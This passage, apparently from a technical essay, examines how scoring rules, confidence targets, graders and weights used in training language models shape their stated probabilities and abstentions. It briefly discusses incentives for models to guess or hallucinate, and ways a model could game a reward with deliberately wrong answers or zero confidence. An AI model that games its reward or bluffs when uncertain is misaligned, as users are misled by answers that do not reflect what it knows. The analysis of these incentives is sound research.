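Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests treat errors instead of asking for a numerical confidence. Each question would come with a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. By the earlier formula for when a belief is worth the risk, answering raises the expected score only if the answer's probability of being correct is above t.

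Many exams already deduct marks for wrong answers. The instructions here also state a confidence target for each question, which is new. If the penalty were hidden, a model that answers whenever it is more than 50% confident would outscore a more cautious model under a light penalty but score lower under a heavy one. With stated targets, a single model could do best at every target by adjusting when it answers. If it answers a question at targets of 0.5 and 0.75 but declines at 0.9, a tester could infer that it is acting as if its confidence were between 0.75 and 0.9.

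The two proposals are more closely related than they look. Multiplying the points by 1 − t leaves the target unchanged but makes a correct answer worth 1 − t and a wrong answer worth −t. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a model with a confidence of q answers whenever the target is below q. If its answer is correct, it earns on average

∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2 = ½[1 − (1 − q)²].

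If its answer is wrong, it loses q²/2 on average. These averages are half the rewards that Damani and colleagues use. Their reward therefore scores a stated confidence as a rule for when to answer or abstain at every possible target. A confidence of 0 amounts to always abstaining, which is why it can't earn more than an honest attempt.

The log score gives so much weight to targets near 0 that one can't build its penalty this way with a finite reward for correctness. The unlimited penalty for confident errors isn't the cause. If we average the original points over all targets, without multiplying by 1 − t, the penalty for a wrong answer also grows without limit as q approaches 1, but the expected score of an honest answer is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is never negative and rises with p.

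A single fixed confidence target gives a model much less incentive to report its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues trained one version with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining, which sets the target at 0.5. When they then told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. Training had only required it to learn whether its confidence was above or below 0.5. This result doesn't count against the proposal of Kalai and colleagues, because their target varies and the model can abstain. Their 2025 paper doesn't report a training experiment with such targets, and leaves open whether existing models would respond to them correctly.

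The scheme also fits some answers badly. A biography may contain nine true claims and one false one, and a person who isn't sure of a date might say "sometime in autumn" instead of guessing or declining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple, but their main point about incentives doesn't depend on this division being complete. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat that point in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version published in *Nature*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, adds that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

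### Calibrated judges and several answers

Rewarding a model for correct answers requires a way to check them. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, use a second language model as a judge when no answer key is available. The judge gives a probability that an answer is correct, and this probability is the reward. They first adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 answers that other models had written and that people or programs had graded.

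They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when they used the answer key. Random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points, which suggests that the judge's probabilities were responsible for most of the gain. The judge's calibration error during training was 0.074, about half the 0.141 they got from the next-token probabilities of the model it was based on. But when they trained only on problems that the small model mostly got wrong, the judge gave the small model's answers an average probability of 0.28, and only 17% were correct. Test accuracy also rose less, by 1.9 points.

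The researchers work for the company that built the judge, and the test covers one small model and one subject. A calibrated judge also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If an answer has a 0.2 probability of being correct, a perfectly calibrated judge gives it an expected reward of 0.2, as an answer key would. The model being trained still gets no extra reward for expressing how uncertain it is.

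Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend the calibration reward to several answers at once. For example, the model gives three possible diagnoses for a patient, with a confidence in each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier penalties. When the model honestly reports a probability of p for an answer, that answer adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This always rises with p, so deliberately giving wrong answers again lowers the expected reward.

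Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 medical cases to give sets of answers, and compared it with a model trained to give one answer, sampled three times. The new model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per set, against 0.65, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the other model. On a programming test, the new model did better on both measures, with 1.38 correct programs per set against 0.89, and 48% of first answers correct against 27%. They also report better calibration for whole sets of answers. When only one answer can be correct, they reward the model for keeping the sum of its confidences at or below 1. This trains the model directly to follow one law of probability, instead of relying on the accuracy score to produce that result.

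When the possible answers form a short, fixed list, the model can give each one a probability, and the developer can score these probabilities directly. The model then can't improve its score by choosing an answer that is sure to fail, so the log score is safe to use. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, say that this direct training has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a calibration reward, without the random variation from sampling answers. They recommend it for decisions such as which office should handle a court document.

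Even probabilities trained to be calibrated can depend on how a question is presented. Antunes and colleagues, who propose a rival design, cite a test of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers. Two opposite descriptions were labeled "yes" and "no", and swapping the labels changed about half of Jev's answers. A person's credence that an injunction was granted, for example, shouldn't depend on whether that outcome is labeled "yes" or "no".

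## Where a developer's preferences enter an accuracy objective

A developer who doesn't want her priorities to shape what a model believes might train it only on a strictly proper score. This works in the best case, where the set of questions is fixed and the model can match the true probability of every answer, given the information it has. If that probability is 0.7, a credence of 0.7 has the best expected Brier, log and spherical scores. A developer who cares ten times as much about medicine as about sport could multiply the penalties for medical questions by ten without changing the best credence in any answer. Developers with very different priorities would then end up with the same model.

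Its users would have no reason to disagree either, because someone who has the true probabilities can minimise any loss by taking the action that is best for that loss at each probability (*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, 2022).

But real models have limited data, size and training time, so they make mistakes, and a developer needs a way to compare those mistakes. Strictly proper rules can rank mistakes differently, as the Brier and log scores did earlier for two rain forecasters. Suppose two statements are both true. Forecaster A has a credence of 0.3 in each, and forecaster B has a credence of 0.98 in one and 0.05 in the other. Lower scores are better, so B does better on the total Brier score (0.90 against 0.98), but A does better on the total log score (2.41 against 3.02). Under both rules, a forecaster certain of both statements would get a perfect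 score.

The rule can also affect what a limited model learns. Suppose three kinds of patient are equally common, and their risks of a disease are 1%, 10% and 22%. A small model can learn to tell only two groups apart, so it has to merge two of the three kinds and give them the same credence. Under any strictly proper rule, the best credence for the merged group is its average risk. If the model merges the 1% and 10% patients and gives them 5.5%, the total expected Brier score for one patient of each kind gets worse by 0.004. If it merges the 10% and 22% patients and gives them 16%, the score gets worse by 0.007. On the log score, the two losses are 0.045 and 0.027. The first grouping is therefore better on the Brier score, but the second is better on the log score.

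Both versions of the model are perfectly calibrated, but they suit different doctors. A doctor who treats patients with a risk above 3% needs the version trained on the log score, because with the other she would treat patients whose risk is 1%. A doctor who treats only patients with a risk above 15% needs the version trained on the Brier score.

### Which choices change the best credence

Some of a developer's choices affect only which mistakes an imperfect model makes. Others change which credence scores best, so they would affect even a model that could match every probability.

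| Choice | Does it change the credence that scores best? |
|---|---|
| Mix of questions | Only if the selection depends on the answers |
| Importance weights | Only if the weights depend on how things turn out |
| Scoring rule | No, if the rule is strictly proper |
| Price of abstaining | No, but it changes when the model should answer |
| Grader | Yes, if the grader's verdicts differ from the truth |
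| Rewards for other aims | Yes, if they depend on the credence |

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 7,076 yes-or-no questions built from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems that had numerical answers and that another model solved no more than 70% of the time. These choices direct a model's limited capacity towards newsworthy events and moderately hard mathematics problems, though they don't determine what it should believe about a given question.

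Selecting questions by their answers can change the probabilities a model learns. If it rains on 30% of days and a developer keeps every wet day but only half of the dry ones, it rains on 46% of the days in her data, and a model trained on them should give rain a probability of 46%. A milder version can arise when a developer adds "none of these" to a multiple-choice question. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a small model that chooses among listed options. In training, its developers add an abstention option to some questions and remove the correct answer from those where abstaining is right. They also include the option in some questions where it is wrong, so its presence doesn't reveal whether it is right. But they still decide how often it is right when it appears, and a model with no other evidence should give it that probability. Turtel and colleagues exclude events that they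 can't resolve unambiguously. This would bias the forecasts toward "yes" if, for example, the unclear cases were usually half-finished peace deals that would mostly have counted as "no".

Developers often set importance weights through sampling rates. Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, trained models to answer biomedical questions and sampled each task in proportion to the square root of its size. A task with 100 times as many examples as another was sampled 10 times as often, so each example from the smaller task had 10 times the weight of one from the larger. Like any fixed positive weights, these don't change which credences are best.

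Weights that depend on the outcome can change which forecast scores best, and a developer can introduce them by accident. Damani and colleagues reinforced responses that scored above the average for the same question, and the standard version of this method also divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 and the model's two forecasts are 0.2 and 0.3. On the Brier score, the forecast of 0.3 does better by 0.15 if the event happens and worse by 0.05 if it doesn't, so on average it does better by 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two margins equal, so the forecast of 0.2 now does better on average, because it scores better 70% of the time. By the same reasoning, 0.1 would beat 0.2. The strictly proper rule now works something like the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which favours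 forecasts of 0 or 1.

Turtel and colleagues leave out this division so that the scoring rule alone sets the size of the reward, and Damani and colleagues leave it out too. A developer who kept it would make her model overconfident without having expressed any preference about confidence.

Developers choose scoring rules for both practical and technical reasons. The developers of *this-that-model-1.0* train on a mixture of the log and Brier scores. They openly state a practical preference for including the Brier score, which penalises errors in the probability their users act on and limits the penalty for rare confident errors. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses the Brier score for a technical reason. Its models produce text without calculating the text's probability, so nobody can compute their log score, but two samples of a model's output are enough to estimate its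 Brier score. The model gains a point for each sample that matches the real text and loses a point if the samples match each other.

Implementation details also affect how much weight a score gives to different decision thresholds. Turtel and colleagues limit all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the log penalty at about 6.9. This removes all weight from decision thresholds beyond those limits, which have infinite total weight under the unlimited log score.

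The scoring rule for abstaining, such as the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose, sets how probable an answer must be before the model should give it, without changing how probable the answer is. But if users see only an answer or "I don't know", without a probability, they can't tell what the model would have output under a different rule.

### What counts as the right answer

A model trained on a grader's verdicts learns to predict those verdicts. Damani and colleagues count an answer to a HotpotQA question as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. Suppose this rule rejects one in ten correct answers because of their wording. An answer with a 0.8 probability of being right then has a 0.72 probability of passing, and a confidence of 0.72 scores best. For some other tests, they used a small language model that graded answers with only "yes" or "no".

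Deka took labels for 243,000 training decisions from the subject tags that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to medical papers. Labels from another language model would have trained the model on that other model's errors. But the library's indexers sometimes omit a tag that applies, and they may have read the full paper, while the trained model is given only the abstract. The credence that scores best is therefore the probability that an indexer added the tag, which can be lower than the probability that the tag applies.

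Even a grader who never makes a mistake needs a definition of the event being forecast. One question in Turtel and colleagues asks whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire by a certain date. A written agreement signed by both governments counts, but an informal understanding or a pause declared by one side doesn't. A separate resolver, which never sees the forecast, decides the outcome from later news. A model could correctly give a formal ceasefire a low probability while giving a high probability to the shooting stopping, so a user who took the forecast as the chance that the shooting will stop would be misled.

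Rewards for other aims are harmless if they don't depend on the credence. Damani and colleagues reward the model for putting its answer, analysis and confidence in the right places, and it can earn this reward whatever confidence it states. Turtel and colleagues penalise unreadable forecasts at least as heavily as the worst readable one, so the model can't gain by failing to answer.

Developers also often penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, to keep training stable. Turtel and colleagues leave this penalty out because it would trade a forecast's quality against its closeness to the old model's forecast. In a simplified version, suppose the true probability is p, the old model's forecast was r, and the developer adds a quarter of the squared distance from r to the Brier score. The best forecast under this objective is (p + 0.25r)/1.25, which is 0.66 when p is 0.7 and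 r is 0.5. A reward for forecasts that users find reassuring would similarly distort them towards what users wanted to hear.

### Experiments that vary only the scoring rule

In theory, a limited model's errors should be smallest where its scoring rule gives the most weight. Turtel and colleagues tested five strictly proper rules on the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, with the same questions and training settings. Two of the rules come from a family with adjustable threshold weightings. One puts most of its weight on low thresholds, peaking at 0.125, and the other on thresholds near 0.5. The researchers scored the results on 965 new questions. Lower values are better in every column.

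| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Weighted towards low thresholds | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Weighted towards 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 |
| No forecasting training | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |

The model trained with most weight near 0.5 did worst of the five trained models, both on the general measures and on its own training rule. Its penalty under that rule was 0.1113, while the other four had penalties between 0.1078 and 0.1107. So training on a rule doesn't reliably produce the model that does best on it. This may be because the rule hardly distinguishes between forecasts far from 0.5, and only 27% of the events in the training questions happened, so many of the training rewards may have carried little information. Turtel and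 colleagues also didn't adjust the training settings to suit each rule.

The table is based on one training run per rule. Across three runs each, the models trained on the log score had a slightly better average Brier score than those trained on the Brier score itself (0.165 against 0.166), but runs with the same rule differed by more than this. A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a clearer contrast. The Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, but the log-trained models' forecasts had less random noise and less tendency to be too high or too low overall. Someone who averages many forecasts might prefer the Brier-trained models, since averaging reduces noise, while someone who acts on a single forecast might prefer the log-trained ones.

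Other comparisons found smaller effects on familiar questions and inconsistent effects on unfamiliar ones. Damani and colleagues trained two versions of the second model, which predicted whether the first model's answers were correct, using the log score for one and the Brier score for the other. Both versions had the same Brier score on HotpotQA, but the log-score version did better on unrelated datasets, with a Brier score of 0.27 against 0.32 (lower is better). When they trained both versions on mathematics instead, the Brier-score version did better on unrelated datasets, with 0.28 against 0.34.

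Deka compared training on the log score alone with training on a mixture that adds the spherical score and, for graded answers, a rule that penalises distant grades more. For both model designs, accuracy on the tasks used in training differed by half a point or less. Calibration was also similar after a standard correction for over- or underconfidence. On new tasks, the log score alone did better by 2.2 points with one design and worse by 1.8 points with the other. When a reinforcement-learning method was used to train on the same mixture, accuracy was 2.5 to 3 points lower than with the log score. Deka attributes most of this loss to how that method rescales rewards.

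In these experiments, a developer who picked a scoring rule to match her priorities often wouldn't have got the errors she was willing to accept. Preferences have a more predictable effect when forecasts are evaluated. Once A and B have made their forecasts, the choice between the log score and the Brier score determines which of them wins.

### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

A tester can avoid choosing a threshold weighting by plotting the results for every threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call this graph a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. It shows the average loss that each forecaster's credences would cause at each decision threshold from 0 to 1. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well as the other on every proper scoring rule.

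The curves for A and B cross. Suppose the two true statements say that two shipments of food are contaminated. A buyer who discards a shipment when its probability of contamination is above 0.2 would discard both using A's forecasts but only one using B's. A buyer with a threshold of 0.5 would discard one using B's forecasts and neither using A's. A does better for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.3, B does better between 0.3 and 0.98, and they tie everywhere else. A gets the better log score because that score gives so much weight to the lower range.

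With a finite set of forecasts, a tester needs to check only the forecasters' stated credences and the points just below them. Ehm and colleagues applied the method to artificial data on ten forecasters and 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in three of the 45 possible pairs. In a comparison of US recession forecasts over 186 quarters, a survey of professional forecasters outperformed a model based on interest rates at every threshold, though the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds.

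Curves can be expected to cross when forecasters have different information or use it imperfectly. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) lists both as reasons why a ranking can depend on the scoring rule, along with small samples. When two forecasters use their information ideally and one knows everything the other knows, the better-informed one scores better on every scoring rule.

Murphy diagrams often leave two forecasters unranked. They also average over the questions, so the tester still decides how much each question counts. For probability forecasts, they work only when there are two possible outcomes, such as a correct or incorrect answer. Ehm and colleagues doubt that probabilities for three or more outcomes can be similarly broken down into simple decisions. A developer also can't use a diagram as a training objective, because training needs a single number for each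 forecast.

### Guarantees for users with unknown goals

A forecaster who scores well on one rule may not help every user. Suppose she says 0.65 on half of all days and 0.05 on the rest, and it rains on 55% of the first group and 5% of the second. Her average Brier score is 0.1525, which is better than the 0.21 she would get by saying 0.3, the overall frequency of rain, every day. A user with a threshold of 0.6 and stakes of 1 who follows her forecasts acts on every day in the first group and loses an average of 0.145 a day. If the user relied on the overall frequency instead, she would never act and would lose an average of 0.12 a day.

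In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove that optimising forecasts for a single scoring rule can't rule out such cases. They propose comparing the forecaster with someone who always states the overall frequency, using every proper scoring rule whose scores stay between fixed limits. They call the forecaster's worst result in these comparisons the U-calibration error. If the average error per forecast approaches zero, no user with limited stakes can do much worse in the long run by following the forecasts than by relying on the overall frequency.

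Ordinary calibration gives the same guarantee but takes longer to reach in the worst case. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method that keeps the total U-calibration error after T forecasts roughly proportional to √T, while no method can keep the total calibration error below the order of T^0.528.

The guarantee is easy to achieve but weak, since a forecaster who always stated the overall frequency would meet it perfectly. It doesn't cover the log score, and it is weaker still when there are more than two outcomes. It applies to methods that adjust their forecasts as outcomes come in, not to a language model whose training has finished.

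Decision calibration measures how much regret forecasts leave a user who takes them at face value. In the rain example, the user with a threshold of 0.6 would have lost 0.025 a day less by not acting when the forecast was 0.65. A user with a threshold of 0.4 would have gained nothing by changing her response, because the forecast and the true frequency of 55% are both above her threshold. A developer who knows which decisions matter can therefore correct only the errors that affect them, but she would then be relying on someone's priorities again. Foster and Hart mention a measure by Hu and Wu that avoids this by covering all bounded payoffs. Good calibration on the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper rule, but Foster and Hart guarantee only that the calibration error on such a rule is at most a multiple of the square root of the Brier calibration error. To guarantee every user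 a tenfold smaller loss from miscalibration, a developer may therefore have to make the Brier calibration error a hundred times smaller.

Omniprediction sets a higher standard than the overall frequency. *Omnipredictors* (2021) defines an omnipredictor as a single model whose predictions can serve a whole family of losses. For each loss, the user converts the predictions without further data, and the result must be almost as good on average as the best rule from some comparison class. To minimise squared error, for example, she keeps the probability as it is, and to minimise absolute error she rounds it to 0 or 1. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) reports efficient methods for all convex losses (those whose penalty never grows more slowly as the error increases), and stresses that the decision-maker can choose her loss after training.

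This comes close to what a developer without priorities of her own would want, but the three kinds of patient show that a small model may not be able to achieve it. Suppose the comparison class contains every rule that sorts patients into two groups, and the losses include those of the doctor with a 3% threshold and the doctor with a 15% threshold. To serve both doctors, an omnipredictor must distinguish all three kinds of patient, which the small model couldn't do under any training objective. The developer also still chooses the comparison class and the population of patients over which the guarantee averages. For quantities with many possible values, such as blood pressure, *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) notes that there is no short way to state the whole distribution, and looks for more compact descriptions.

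### Leaving the threshold to the user

A developer can avoid choosing how to score abstentions by having the model report a probability and letting each user decide when to act on it, as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do. Deka's models work this way. In one test, the 20% of questions on which a small model was least confident went to a much larger one, Gemma-4-31B. On an accuracy scale that corrects for lucky guesses, the combination scored 68.4, compared with 59.5 for the small model alone and 62.1 for Gemma alone. A hospital with more money or less tolerance for error could send a larger share of questions to the larger model.

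Letting users choose their own thresholds leaves one value judgement to the people it affects, but it relies on the probabilities being accurate near those thresholds. Deka found that good calibration on familiar tasks didn't carry over to all new ones, and advises users to test a threshold on their own material first. Many chatbot users never choose a threshold, so the developer has to set a default or decide when the model should write "probably" instead of "certainly".

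### What can be removed and what can only be disclosed

A critic could use Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses to object that trying to separate epistemic value from practical preferences is misplaced, because whoever chooses the questions and the grader has already made value judgements. That premise is true, since no list of questions is neutral and a model can't learn from every possible question.

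A developer's values can affect the choice of a question and the choice of an answer in different ways. Suppose one developer cares about wars and another about football, and the available evidence gives a ceasefire a probability of 0.1. The second developer's model will probably be worse at forecasting ceasefires, but both developers can agree that 0.1 is the right forecast and that a model which gives 0.25 has made a mistake. Now suppose a third developer dreads missing a ceasefire and triples the penalty for errors when one happens. Her model scores best by forecasting 0.25, so she doesn't count that forecast as a mistake, and better data won't correct it.

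Developers can remove the preferences that work in this third way. They can keep weights and selection independent of the outcomes, leave out penalties that pull credences away from the true probabilities, and have the model report probabilities instead of setting a score for abstaining. They can also reduce a grader's errors by checking a sample of its verdicts. The remaining choices of scoring rule and weights matter less as the model gets closer to the true probabilities, so more capacity and better data reduce their effect.

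Developers have to set the mix of questions, the fixed weights, the threshold weighting of the training score and the definition of a correct answer, and treating everything equally is also a setting. Ehm and colleagues say that anyone who pays forecasters by results ought to disclose the score, as organisers of forecasting competitions often do. A developer who trains a model on a score is in a similar position. Disclosure varies. Turtel and colleagues publish their rules, limits and penalties, although they built their questions with their company's proprietary software. According to Deka, the training objective of Jev, the commercial decision model, isn't public.

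Users can sometimes undo a developer's preference if it is disclosed. If the third developer announces that she tripled the penalty, a user can divide the odds implied by 0.25 by three and recover a probability of 0.1, provided the model has learned the distorted probability accurately. Disclosing a fixed weighting is less useful because it shows what the developer was aiming for but not which errors remain, and in the experiments the same rule left different errors on different tasks. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from the model's losses at each threshold on patients like the hospital's own.
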